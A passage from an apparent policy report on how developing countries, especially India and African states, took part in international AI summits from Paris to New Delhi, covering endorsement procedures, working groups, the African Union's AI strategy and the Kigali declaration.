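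The EU went through several formal steps to endorse the Paris statement, although none of the summit texts is binding. The Commission received authority to negotiate on 2 December 2024, according to a note from the Council of the European Union. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all member states had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened. A signature therefore does not necessarily mean that a government was persuaded by anything said at a summit.

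Endorsing the New Delhi text committed countries to particularly little. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in it, and the signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" new initiatives, without undertaking to pay for or join them. An article by Research ICT Africa says that the signatories committed to formally adopting frameworks for sovereign AI and for digital public infrastructure across borders, but the text contains no such commitment. The same article more accurately calls the declaration's governance commitments minimal and "operationally thin". Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, likewise found it short of operational detail. The endorsers include Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and China, and a text acceptable to all of them was unlikely to require much of Bhutan or Paraguay.

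Signing a non-binding agreement can still have consequences. Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on the supply chain for AI, is non-binding, but its declaration describes signature as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". In August 2026 the South African news site TechCentral reported on a leaked draft letter in which the US government warned signatories of another American statement on AI against also joining a rival Chinese-led organisation. A country that signs can therefore lose its freedom to work with both sides. No government is known to have attached such a condition to a summit declaration, so poorer countries can endorse one more easily, but their endorsement also gives them little to bargain with.

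The lists are also a poor record of attendance. The New Delhi declaration was issued on behalf of participants who gathered there on 19 February, but its list does not separate them from the countries that joined later. It also omits at least ten countries that attended if 100 were represented, as the Indian foreign ministry said, or at least 28 if the technology minister's figure of 118 is correct. Some may have objected to the wording. Others may have sent officials who lacked the authority to endorse anything, or needed cabinet approval that did not come in time.

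Governments seldom say which of these applies to them. Britain explained its refusal in Paris, but the absences of poorer countries have drawn far less attention. Brazil's absence from the Seoul statement is hard to read as opposition to the summit series, because Brazil endorsed the Bletchley text before it and the next two texts after it. Nigeria and South Africa both signed the Kigali declaration on AI ten months before the New Delhi summit. Asked about Pax Silica, South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, told TechCentral that the government would consider any multilateral declaration "on its merits and through the correct diplomatic processes". His answer doesn't show whether South Africa considered and rejected the New Delhi text or never got round to it.

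## India as co-chair in Paris and host in New Delhi

India is the only developing country that has helped to run an AI summit. If co-chairing or hosting a summit gives a developing country more influence, India's experience should show it. Whether other developing countries benefited from India's role is a separate question.

### How France came to invite India

The French minister Clara Chappaz announced on 15 January 2025 that India would co-chair the summit. The news agency AFP's report of the announcement, carried in Firstpost's *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump* (2025), called the summit "French-organised". It was less than four weeks away, and EU member states already had a draft of the statement. India probably knew of its role before the public did. But when Modi met the French president, Emmanuel Macron, in November 2024, he greeted the summit as another country's project. He "welcomed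 the initiative of President Macron to organise" it, according to an Indian government account in Free Press Journal's *France To Host AI Summit On Feb 11-12*.

The choice of India as co-chair had more to do with Franco-Indian relations than with AI. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, links it to the 25th anniversary of the two countries' strategic partnership and their growing agreement on digital regulation. Modi had been guest of honour at Bastille Day in 2023, and Macron was chief guest at India's Republic Day the following January. *India's Modi heads to Paris as co-chair of AI summit*, by Pene-Lassus, quotes Sylvia Malinbaum, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, on the countries' shared attachment to "independence and strategic autonomy". Both governments want room to manoeuvre between Washington and Beijing.

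India also helped France respond to a common criticism of the first summit, at Bletchley. Ray describes the complaint that representation of the Global South there was "symbolic at best". A co-chair with 1.4 billion people was a strong response, but France chose India, which had no mandate from other developing countries.

Modi had other business in France. The India–France joint statement issued after the visit covers submarines, missiles, helicopter engines and small nuclear reactors, and repeats French support for a permanent Indian seat on the UN Security Council. With these interests at stake, India had little reason to quarrel with France over the wording of a non-binding text on AI.

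### What the co-chair did

India contributed most visibly to the preparations through the working group on governance, which Abhishek Singh, a senior official in the Indian IT ministry, chaired with the French digital ambassador, Henri Verdier. The group included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. Its job was to map the fields that AI governance should cover. According to Singh and Verdier, it was clear from the start that governance could mean codes of conduct, voluntary commitments or open standards, and did not have to mean regulation. In its conclusions, the group included linguistic diversity, market structure and democratic access to AI resources among these fields. It also rated public infrastructure, open standards and skills as highly as "texts or commitments".

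Indian ministers have promoted public digital infrastructure for years, so this last conclusion could well reflect Indian influence. It is hard to be sure, because France had signed a memorandum with India covering the same subject in 2023, and Verdier may have wanted the wording just as much.

The group settled little else. Its discussions on making national standards and policies compatible were "inconclusive". Singh and Verdier thought the world needed a designed system of AI governance, but conceded that the group had not properly debated it. The group also compiled a review of existing governance initiatives from information reported by the organisations behind them. The rapporteurs chose not to publish the review because they could not verify the entries. They shared it instead with members, the international organisations concerned and officials working on a UN digital agreement. Most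 developing countries were outside the group, so they had no direct access to the review.

India also worked on its position in talks with French experts. *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*, published by the Indian government's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, describes discussions about sharing the benefits of AI with low-income countries and about a "techno-legal" approach, which builds legal requirements into the design of technical systems. On 7 February, India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told reporters that India wanted a "positive agenda", with equitable access to AI and less risk of a wider digital divide, according to the Ministry of External Affairs' *Transcript of Special Briefing by Foreign Secretary on Prime Minister’s overseas visit* (2025). By then the text was nearly final, so anything India wanted in it probably had to be there already.

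After the summit, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that India had "played a pivotal role in shaping the summit's leaders statement", according to Daily Excelsior's *India played pivotal role in shaping Paris AI summit leaders’ statement*. He listed themes such as greater access to AI infrastructure and AI in the public interest, but cited no wording that India had proposed. Two days earlier, the prime minister's website, PMIndia, had given nearly the same list as topics of the summit's discussions. Several of these themes had been part of the French plan since 2024, though Vaishnaw may still be right, since a co-chair could presumably have blocked a sentence it disliked.

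France controlled most of the practical arrangements. Macron's envoy ran the preparations, with advice from a steering committee of about 30 countries and international institutions, according to the French foreign ministry. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* says the organisers involved more than 700 stakeholders in the five working groups and consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. Macron invited Donald Trump, hosted the leaders' dinner and called on Modi to open the plenary. In the joint statement, Modi congratulated him on "France's successful organization" of the summit. India gave the first speech, co-chaired one working group and gained a strong claim to host the next meeting.

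### Modi's two addresses

Modi began his opening address by saying that an AI app can explain a medical report in plain language. But if asked to draw someone writing with their left hand, he said, the app will most likely show them using their right, because right-handed writing dominates the training data. He used the example to argue for data sets free from bias. The full text of the address is on PMIndia.

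He accepted that countries needed common standards to address risks and build trust, but his main argument was that "governance is also about ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South". He said capacities were most lacking there, "be it compute power, talent, data, or the financial resources".

Managing AI's risks is mainly the duty of the few states where companies develop frontier AI. If governance also means providing access, a government that tests its models carefully but shares no compute has done only part of its job. Modi called on countries to pool resources and talent and to develop open-source systems, but he did not go as far as saying who should contribute or how much.

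Modi offered India's digital public infrastructure as a model. This infrastructure consists of shared systems on which government agencies and private companies can build their own services. India's best-known systems are Aadhaar for identity, UPI for payments and DigiLocker for official documents. Modi said that India had built this infrastructure for over 1.4 billion people "at a very low cost". The attraction for a poorer government is that it could give people useful digital services without owning a frontier AI model.

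The comparison with AI has limits, though. An extra payment costs very little to process, while AI models need expensive chips to train and use computing power each time someone asks a question. *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that supports India's role as host, acknowledges that the Indian systems have also raised questions about privacy, data security and the exclusion of people who lack documents or digital access. Its suggestion that other countries could learn from India's difficulties as well as its successes seems right, but Modi mentioned only the successes.

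He dealt with superintelligence in a few lines near the end. "Some people worry about machines becoming superior in intelligence to humans," he said, and replied that only humans hold the key to their collective future. He proposed no tests or limits. He covered cyber security, disinformation and deepfakes in one sentence and job losses in a paragraph, in which he said that technology changes the nature of work and creates new kinds of jobs, so people need new skills.

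In his brief closing address, also on PMIndia, Modi welcomed two French initiatives, an AI foundation and a council for sustainable AI. He said that the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works on AI policy with the OECD, should become "truly global in nature" and more inclusive of the Global South's priorities. The OECD's members are mostly rich countries, so Modi was asking for a change to an existing institution. Whether that change happens is easier to check than most of what leaders said in Paris.

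A year later, India's IT ministry hosted a meeting of the partnership's council in New Delhi during the summit. Ministers from Singapore and South Korea chaired the meeting, according to GPAI (2026). Bringing the council to India gave developing countries a convenient chance to be heard, but it did not by itself make the partnership more global, because that depends on its membership and what it works on.

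Modi ended by saying that India "would be happy to host the next Summit". OdishaBytes reported that Macron's office confirmed India as the host the same day. The summit was initially planned for later in 2025 but was delayed until February 2026.

### What India wanted, and whom it spoke for

India's first aim was to raise its international standing. Vaishnaw called Modi the "voice of the Global South", a description India has good reason to encourage because it wants a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Tech Policy Press, an American publication, argued before the New Delhi summit that the Modi government treats the leadership of international forums as "prestige projects". During its G20 presidency in 2023, India had promoted its digital infrastructure with help from industry, the World Bank and the UN's development agency. Tech Policy Press expected India to continue this promotion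 at the AI summit, given how much Modi had emphasized the subject in Paris.

India also wanted investment. Modi and Macron addressed a forum of French and Indian chief executives straight after the Paris summit. A week before the New Delhi summit, the Indian government's Press Information Bureau published *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), which listed large commitments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google to data centres and AI in India. Other developing countries want the same companies to build in their territory, so India competes with them for this investment.

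The third aim was to avoid binding rules. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the IT ministry, said after Paris that the emphasis had been on "innovation-driven AI". *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, published by MP-IDSA, a defence think tank in New Delhi, recommended voluntary mechanisms and outcomes "aligned with India's strategic interests". This was compatible with Modi's call for "governance and standards", which The Wire, an Indian news site, contrasted with the American and British refusals to sign, because India could favour common standards that were voluntary. None of the summits produced binding rules, so India gave up little by pursuing this aim.

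Other developing countries may share some of this caution, especially if they hope to build an AI industry. But a small state that only buys AI services could reasonably want firm obligations on foreign developers, because it has little power to bargain with them alone. India's market is large enough for it to negotiate with the companies directly.

India's capacity also sets it apart from most of the countries it claimed to speak for. Talent was one of four things Modi said the Global South lacked, but in the same speech he claimed that India had "one of the world's largest AI talent pools". In February 2025 Vaishnaw said the government was giving Indian start-ups and academics access to more than 18,000 GPUs, the processors commonly used for AI, at a subsidised price. A year later PIB put the figure at over 38,000, plus 1,050 TPUs, another type of AI chip, for less than 100 rupees an hour,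 which it said was under half the global rate. It also counted over 7,400 data sets on a national platform. These are the government's own figures, and they do not make India a frontier developer, but few other developing countries could publish a similar list.

In Paris, India offered to "share its experience and expertise" with others. This is useful, particularly to a ministry designing a payment system or a translation service, but it demanded less of India than sharing computing hardware would have. India's subsidised chips were for Indian users, and the government set aside 3,000 newer GPUs for "sovereign and strategic applications".

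On chips, however, India's position is closer to that of other developing countries. The AI chip export rules that the United States published in January 2025 put India in the middle tier, with most of the world (Ray wrongly places it in the lowest), and would have denied it the free access given to close American allies. Washington withdrew the rules that May, but India still depends on chips whose export a foreign government can restrict. India also has 22 official languages, so its complaint that AI works badly outside English is as genuine as Kenya's or Indonesia's.

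India's claim to speak for the Global South is weakest where it has rivals or ambitions of its own. India fought a four-day conflict with Pakistan in 2025, as GMF's *Going Big on Applied AI* notes in describing the diplomacy around the summit, and Pakistan has never endorsed a summit declaration. In Africa, India has its own interests to pursue. African governments may gain from partnerships with India, but that does not make it their representative. The French development agency proposed a preparatory event in Paris before the New Delhi summit, citing India's ambition to strengthen its African partnerships as one reason, according to the agency's *Pré-événement du AI Summit à Paris* (2026).

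### The seven working groups

As host, India could decide the summit's structure, which in Paris it had inherited from France. It set up seven working groups, one for each "chakra" of the later declaration, and only one was mainly about safety. PIB wrote that over 100 countries had "engaged" through the groups, compared with 29 in the Paris group on governance. PIB did not say how many had attended regularly or commented on a draft. The table matches each group with the product mentioned in the declaration, as described in a policy brief by the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries.

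| Working group | Focus | Product in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | Skills and changes in work | Guiding principles on reskilling |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | AI designed for diverse communities | Voluntary platform for sharing knowledge |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Transparency, accountability and shared safeguards | Framework for a "Trusted AI Commons" |
| Science | Research and scientific collaboration | Network of AI for science institutions |
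| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | AI that uses fewer resources | Guiding principles on resilient and efficient AI |
| Democratizing AI Resources | Access to compute, data and infrastructure | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic Development and Social Good | Uses that raise productivity and development | Global AI Impact Commons |

India chaired all seven groups alongside international co-chairs, according to a conference report by the Carnegie Endowment. France co-chaired the group on resilience, innovation and efficiency, as a second India–France joint statement on PMIndia confirms, so the two governments that had led the Paris summit worked together again, this time with India as host. The arrangement gave co-chairs more say over their subject than an ordinary delegation had, but prevented them from taking a group in a direction India opposed.

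A co-chair probably had the most influence over its own working group's product. NeGD's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Mumbai* (2026), an Indian government notice for a meeting on 8 January, describes the groups' purpose as to "explore insights and policy ideas", identify challenges and share best practices. These tasks were useful, but they did not include negotiating the declaration. The summit was also less than six weeks away, which left little time to turn a new idea from Mumbai into wording that dozens of governments could approve.

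In addition, the declaration only "takes note" of each group's product, so governments could endorse it without agreeing to what the products said. A co-chair could win a strong sentence in the charter on access to AI resources, for example, without committing other governments to it. Still, even a weak mention gave each product more publicity than a separate report would have had.

India controlled the last stage. Vaishnaw held back the final statement to gain signatories, but he did not suggest that the groups or their co-chairs were still working on the wording. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on the afternoon of 21 February.

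### What observers made of New Delhi

Supporters mostly praise the change of subject. The South Centre, whose members include India, concluded that the summit had shown how the needs of developing countries could be central to the global AI agenda. Nidhi Singh of the Carnegie Endowment's Indian centre argued more specifically that the summit established development outcomes and getting AI to people at the "last mile" as "legitimate organizing principles for global AI cooperation", which need not wait until governments have settled questions of safety. The list of working groups supports this view, whereas at Bletchley inequality had been only part of the subject of one roundtable.

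France deserves some of the credit for this, because it had already made public interest AI one of its five themes. GMF sees New Delhi's emphasis on large-scale use as building on what France had begun. But India went further by organising a whole summit around access and use. It could do so because it was the host, which again suggests that hosting gives a country much more influence than co-chairing in a summit series without rules.

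Even critics such as Alanoca and Okolo agree that the agenda had become less centred on the West, but they object that private companies had too much control over what terms like "sovereignty" came to mean. They argue that if a government builds essential services on a company's closed model that it cannot audit, calling the result sovereign is little more than marketing. This should especially worry developing countries, many of which are likely to buy foreign models rather than train their own. Alanoca and Okolo also report a complaint by Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, that the summit's dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. The timing was awkward for officials from countries such as Indonesia, Bangladesh and Senegal, even though the host was a developing country.

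India's own material gives good support to the charge that the summit was a national showcase. In the PIB paper, the sections on the seven groups mostly describe Indian programmes, rankings and investments. The paper names no other developing country. Any government's press office would write some of this, and a host that has built useful systems has good reason to show them. But the paper also presents the groups as a framework for global cooperation, and a reader in Kenya or Bolivia would learn little from it about their own government's contribution.

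India's claims would also have been more useful with better evidence. Before the summit, the post on the OECD site had urged governments to bring clear baselines and transparent evaluations instead of statements of intent. PIB reported that AI advisory tools had raised farm productivity by "up to 30–50%" in some state-level projects. It gave neither a baseline nor a method, so an agriculture ministry in another country could not tell from the figure whether to copy the tools.

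The South Centre's brief, though friendly, also shows how weak the commitments were. It calls the declaration's language "aspirational" and says the outcomes still need effective implementation, mainly through the United Nations. Some of the more specific commitments came from AI companies, which promised to publish insights into how people use AI and to strengthen testing across languages and cultures. If they keep the second promise, speakers of poorly served languages could benefit directly. But that promise is voluntary, and the companies are to report their own progress through a scheme that originated in the G7, which has no developing country among its members.

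The wider agenda may at least outlast its Indian host, since Switzerland has kept prosperity "for all" among its priorities for Geneva.

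## African states and the African Union

Africa has more governments than any other region, but its share of the signatories of the summit declarations falls further below its share of UN seats than any other region's. African governments can take joint positions through the African Union (AU), which has had a common AI strategy since July 2024. Most AU members also signed their own declaration in Kigali in April 2025. Yet they showed little sign of a common position at the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

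### How the African Union made its strategy

The African Union had no common AI strategy to take to Bletchley or Seoul. Its Executive Council, a body of ministers from the member states, adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra two months after the Seoul summit.

The African Union Commission's infrastructure and energy department led the drafting of the strategy. It worked with the AU's working group on AI, officials from five regional economic blocs, UN agencies and Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 African countries that promotes digital policy. Consulting so many bodies gave the strategy broad backing, but it takes time and would be hard to do for a summit text that is still changing two weeks before the meeting.

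The strategy's summary lists five focus areas: securing the benefits of AI for African people and businesses, addressing its risks, building capabilities such as compute, data and skills, cooperating within Africa and abroad, and attracting investment. A later list in the document adds governance as a sixth. The strategy sorts the risks of AI into four groups.

| Risk group | Examples in the strategy |
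|---|---|
| Environmental risks | Carbon emissions, water for cooling data centres, electronic waste |
| System-level risks | Bias and discrimination, breaches of privacy |
| Structural risks | Wider gender gaps, job losses, unequal access to AI, threats to intellectual property |
| Risks to African values | Disinformation, election manipulation, foreign influence, misuse of indigenous knowledge |

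*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) contrasts these groups of harms with the European Union's AI Act, which ranks uses of AI from unacceptable to minimal risk. A European company can use the ranking to work out which rules apply to its product. A government can use the African groups to decide what kinds of harm to look for, but not how strictly to regulate a particular system. The paper connects the group of environmental harms with Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil, much of it caused by foreign companies.

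The African Union's Continental AI Strategy gives less space to severe risks from advanced models, but it does cover them. Its list of threats from generative AI to digital security, political systems and physical infrastructure comes from a British government paper written for the first summit, at Bletchley. The strategy also calls for the Commission to lead Africa's part in debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The first summit therefore had some influence on African policy, although only three African states attended.

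Okolo and Raji describe the African Union's AI strategy as non-binding guidance that could become the basis for a binding regional agreement. For now, each state makes its own laws. Nigeria and Kenya both had AI bills in 2023, before the strategy existed.

The strategy also explains why African governments are often missing from international talks on AI. Most meetings take place in cities in rich countries, which are expensive to reach. Officials may not hear about an event in time, and some lack the technical background to follow it. African experts are often prominent at these meetings, but the strategy treats this as a symptom of brain drain. It proposes that the Commission coordinate African participation, publicise major events, train diplomats and hold workshops to agree common positions beforehand. It also calls for AU members to bid to host global AI events.

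These proposals are sensible, but they depend on AU members seeing a summit's draft early enough to discuss it. They also give the AU Commission much less authority than the European Commission had when it negotiated the Paris text for EU members, so AU members can attend the same workshop and still take different positions at the summit.

### The Kigali declaration

African governments had their own AI summit in Rwanda on 3 and 4 April 2025, less than two months after the Paris summit. A Rwandan technology centre and the country's ICT ministry hosted it with the World Economic Forum. Over 2,000 delegates of at least 97 nationalities attended, according to C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025). Brookings' *AI is not Africa's savior* puts attendance at almost 2,000 and says that many observers saw the summit as the first major international forum to represent African perspectives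 comprehensively.

Foreign companies and foundations were still prominent. The programme listed Bill Gates as a speaker in the opening session, before any African minister, and Sam Altman of OpenAI later that day. An American firm distributed the event's web page in the United States on behalf of the Rwanda Development Board. Rwanda used its summit partly to attract investors, as India did a year later.

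The main result was the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. AI Expo Africa's copy lists 52 states, the African Union and Smart Africa as signatories, which matches the total of 54 given by CIL (2025), a centre for international law in Singapore. Ministers and officials signed the declaration. Its preamble refers to the "foundational outcomes" of Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, so they evidently saw it as building on the summit series, even though 45 of the 52 states had endorsed none of the three earlier texts.

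Most of the commitments are about building an AI industry. The signatories promised AI education for young people, stronger doctoral programmes, open data sets in fields such as health and farming, and regional data centres joined by a fast network. They pledged to take an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI and to use the continent's free trade area to help companies sell across borders. They also backed an African scientific panel on AI. The text calls for safeguards against harm but contains nothing specific about frontier models.

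The Kigali text is worded more firmly than anything in the New Delhi declaration. African ministers wrote "we shall" in Kigali, while the signatories in New Delhi mostly took note of voluntary initiatives. However, the Kigali text sets no deadlines, and the only sum of money in it is for the proposed fund.

The AU strategy had given the Commission the role of coordinating African policy on AI. In the Kigali declaration, the signatories also backed an Africa AI Council, led by Smart Africa's steering committee, which the Commission co-chairs with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The two structures need not conflict, because the Commission has a role in both, but a summit host that wants to consult "Africa" on AI now has two bodies it could approach.

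The Council was also slow to start. Smart Africa's board, chaired by the Rwandan president, Paul Kagame, formally established it in November 2025 (allAfrica, *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council*, 2025), three months before the New Delhi summit. Wolfenden's *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting* (2026) was published on 3 March 2026, after the summit had ended. The Council therefore had little opportunity to prepare a common African position for New Delhi.

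### The $60 billion fund

The Kigali declaration promised a $60 billion Africa AI Fund that would combine public, private and philanthropic money and invest in infrastructure, African companies, training and research. The declaration says that the fund "will be established" but does not say who would establish it or who would pay.

Nine months later the fund was still largely a plan, according to News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). It had no binding formula for contributions and no public timetable, and nobody had settled how to divide the cost between governments, development banks and investors. A Senegalese official had said in May 2025 that nothing concrete would happen before the next AU summit, citing a lack of transparency about how the fund would be run. A Moroccan representative was more hopeful because someone had at least estimated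 its cost.

African governments could not easily have paid for the AI fund themselves. Public debt averaged 66% of GDP across the continent in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it. Africa also has an overall infrastructure funding gap of $68 billion to $100 billion a year, according to estimates given by News Ghana. The entire AI fund would not cover one year of that gap.

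There is no evidence that the fund had started by December 2026. Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) reports that the Africa AI Council now has a working group on investment and describes a new network of experts to support the Council, but does not mention the fund. In November Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, proposed a different fund of $10 billion to anchor a wider $50 billion effort, according to Whitehead's *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (2026). He would have had less reason to propose it if the Kigali fund had been raising money successfully.

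The African Development Bank (AfDB) and the UN Development Programme have a more modest plan, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which they launched at the Nairobi AI Forum on 9 and 10 February 2026. It aims to mobilise up to $10 billion and create 40 million jobs by 2035, according to AfDB's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). By October the bank was saying the initiative would contribute to 25 million new jobs, and the partners were still trying to move "from launch to delivery", according to its statement in allAfrica's *African Development Bank and UNDP Advance Ai 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). The lower figure suggests that the original estimate was rough. Still, the plan names the institutions responsible and sets an annual target of $1 billion, while the Kigali declaration did neither for its fund.

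### Rwanda, Kenya and Nigeria

Rwanda, Kenya and Nigeria were the only African states at the first summit, and they have remained among the most active.

Rwanda has gained influence mostly by hosting meetings and co-chairing international bodies. It hosted the Kigali summit and co-chaired the working group on human capital for New Delhi, according to Lillian Nalwoga of CIPESA, a Ugandan policy centre. The group's subject fitted African priorities, since talent is the first heading in the Kigali declaration. In July 2026 Kagame became co-chair of the AI for Good Global Commission, a UN-backed body, alongside Marc Benioff, head of the American software company Salesforce (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026). Africans hold eight seats on the commission (Whitehead, *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*, 2026). Few countries of Rwanda's size hold comparable roles in AI diplomacy.

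Kenya has a special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, so foreign governments can deal with the same senior official at each meeting. Kenya also belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. It sent its prime cabinet secretary, Musalia Mudavadi, to Kigali, where he was due to appear with the presidents of Rwanda and Togo. In February 2026 Nairobi hosted the AI forum at which the African Development Bank launched its initiative, and a week later Kenya sent a minister to New Delhi.

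Nigeria has been less consistent, endorsing the first three summit texts but not the fourth, though its government remained interested in AI. Its communications minister, Bosun Tijani, was on the opening panel in Kigali. In June 2026 he presented his vision for a National AI Trust, which he described as the first institution of its kind in the world, according to Whitehead's *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust* (2026).

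### South Africa's G20 route

South Africa attended neither of the first two summits. It endorsed the Paris statement but not the New Delhi one. As the 2025 president of the G20, the group of large economies, it could set an agenda and chair meetings, which no African state has been able to do at an AI summit.

The G20 also suited the AU better because, as a full member since 2023, it did not need an invitation from a host. The continental strategy had recommended using that membership to form partnerships on AI. The Commission gave a keynote address at a G20 meeting on "AI for Africa", which the South African minister Solly Malatsi and ministers from other G20 countries attended. According to the speech published by the African Union, the meeting's theme was "Unlocking AI potential for Africa’s Development and prosperity", which is nearly identical to the strategy's subtitle, "Harnessing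 AI for Africa’s Development and Prosperity". The similarity is modest evidence that a continental position reached the agenda of a wider group of governments. The record of the four AI summits contains nothing as clear.

The G20 route has limits too. A presidency lasts a year, and the group's statements are not binding. The United States boycotted the leaders' meeting in Johannesburg in November 2025 and then took over the presidency. South Africa and the AU are the only African members, so countries such as Ghana and Zambia have to rely on one of them to raise their concerns.

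### Africa in New Delhi

India presented its summit as a chance for developing countries to set the terms. Nalwoga wrote that people had expected a platform for cooperation among poorer countries, but African voices were largely missing from the high-level sessions. By her count, Mauritius and Seychelles were the only African countries to send a head of state, while Egypt, Kenya, Rwanda and Togo sent ministers. The Indian foreign ministry counted 20 world leaders and 45 ministerial delegations. If both counts are right, African countries sent about a tenth of the leaders and a tenth of the ministerial delegations.

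Nalwoga also wrote that 11 African countries endorsed the declaration. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, lists 12: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania. This early list and the final one have the same 12 African countries, so late additions don't explain the difference, and Nalwoga probably miscounted. Her larger point holds, since 41 of the 52 states that signed the Kigali declaration did not endorse the one in New Delhi.

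The countries that sent senior delegations were not always the ones that endorsed the text. Nalwoga reported that Togo sent a minister, but it is not on the list of endorsers. Seven of the 12 endorsers, including Ethiopia and Tanzania, are not among the countries from which she reported a leader or minister. Endorsing the text may have required little more of them than a junior delegation or an exchange between the foreign ministry and an Indian embassy.

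The African Union Commission is also missing from India's list, although it signed the Paris statement. No body on the list could therefore claim to represent the continent. The list does include the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, so India did accept organisations. The Commission had a strategy to promote and officials who worked on AI. Neither the Commission nor India is known to have explained the absence.

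### Why so few endorsed the text

African countries have made up only 11% to 13% of the signatories at every summit, so New Delhi was not unusual. Something particular to that summit could explain why one government stayed away, but not why Africa's share has been low throughout.

Attendance and signatures at other meetings weaken the case that a calendar clash explains the missing African endorsements in New Delhi. The AU Commission signed in Paris at the same time of year, and Kenya took part in both the New Delhi summit and the Nairobi forum held the week before. Senior officials did have a crowded month, since AU leaders hold their annual summit in Addis Ababa in mid-February, close to the dates of both the Paris and New Delhi meetings. Ramadan also began during the Indian summit, which was inconvenient for Muslim delegates, but Egypt, Gambia, Morocco and Senegal, all mainly Muslim, endorsed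 the text.

Cost explains small delegations better than it explains missing signatures. Flights and hotels for a minister and advisers are a burden on a small ministry, and Nalwoga lists limited money for global meetings among Africa's difficulties. But a government could endorse the declaration without paying for travel, because India was still adding names after the summit.

Nalwoga suggests that India may have consulted African stakeholders too little, or that its agenda did not match African priorities. She infers this mainly from the low number of endorsements, which could have other causes. The agendas look similar, since both the Kigali and New Delhi texts emphasise skills, access to computing and the use of AI for development. Poor consultation is more plausible, because India kept the final text private until the summit ended, and governments outside the working groups may have had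 little time to consider it. But Rwanda co-chaired one of those groups, so India did not leave Africa out altogether.

African governments also had little to gain by endorsing the declaration. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* found that the declaration did little to resolve gaps in infrastructure, compute or capital, and that the summit produced no new coalition of countries. Paris had created a coalition on AI and the environment, which Kenya and Morocco joined, and an £80 million programme for AI in Africa had accompanied Bletchley. A busy ministry may leave a text that offers so little unsigned out of indifference rather than opposition.

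Some governments may prefer other venues. African officials had more control at the Kigali and Nairobi meetings and in the G20 than they had in New Delhi. But Rwanda and Kenya, where those meetings took place, also endorsed all four summit texts, so other venues do not seem to have replaced the summits for them. A preference for other venues could better explain South Africa's choices, since it chaired the G20 in 2025 and did not endorse the New Delhi text.

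The number of officials working on AI probably matters more than any of these factors. Okolo and Raji list 13 African countries that had an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. Six of them (46%) endorsed the New Delhi text, compared with six of the other 41 African UN members (15%). A government with an AI policy is likely to have an official whose job includes reading a summit declaration and getting a minister to approve it. The numbers are small, and countries with a policy may also be more interested in AI, but the pattern fits the low African share at every summit. Ties with India probably also helped, since five of the 12 African endorsers are Indian Ocean islands or have an Indian Ocean coast.

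Nigeria and South Africa do not fit this explanation. Both have ministries able to handle a four-page declaration, and both had endorsed the Paris text. They may have objected to something, or the paperwork may have been delayed in a cabinet office, but the public record does not show which.

### From New Delhi to Geneva

African leaders have since given AI more attention at their own meetings. It "took centre stage" at the Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi on 12 May 2026, according to Ndege's *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (2026). A few years earlier, African AI policy mostly covered ethics, digital literacy and support for start-ups. Governments were now discussing cloud infrastructure, control over data, shared regional computing and models in local languages. Presidents are more likely to follow a summit about an electricity-intensive data centre in their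 own country than one about ethical principles.

The Africa AI Council has also become better organised. Its six working groups cover infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance, closely following the headings of the Kigali declaration. On 1 December 2026 Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched a network of officials, researchers and business people to help these groups with specific problems through short projects. Africapreneurs gives no dates for the first projects.

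None of the six groups is devoted to safety, although Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* had recommended a temporary one, followed by a permanent regional task force. The governance group may cover safety, but if it doesn't, African delegations could be poorly prepared for half of the Geneva agenda, which includes trustworthy and safe AI. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found that only 26.8% of the African states it assessed had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

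After the New Delhi summit, Nalwoga urged African governments to use the AU strategy to form common negotiating positions, which suggests that they had not done so before. The strategy already provides for workshops to agree on such positions, and the long gap before the Geneva summit leaves time to hold them. An African government could also bid to host a summit, as the strategy advises. Switzerland is hosting in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028, so the first opening would be in 2029.

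## Latin American, South Asian and Southeast Asian states

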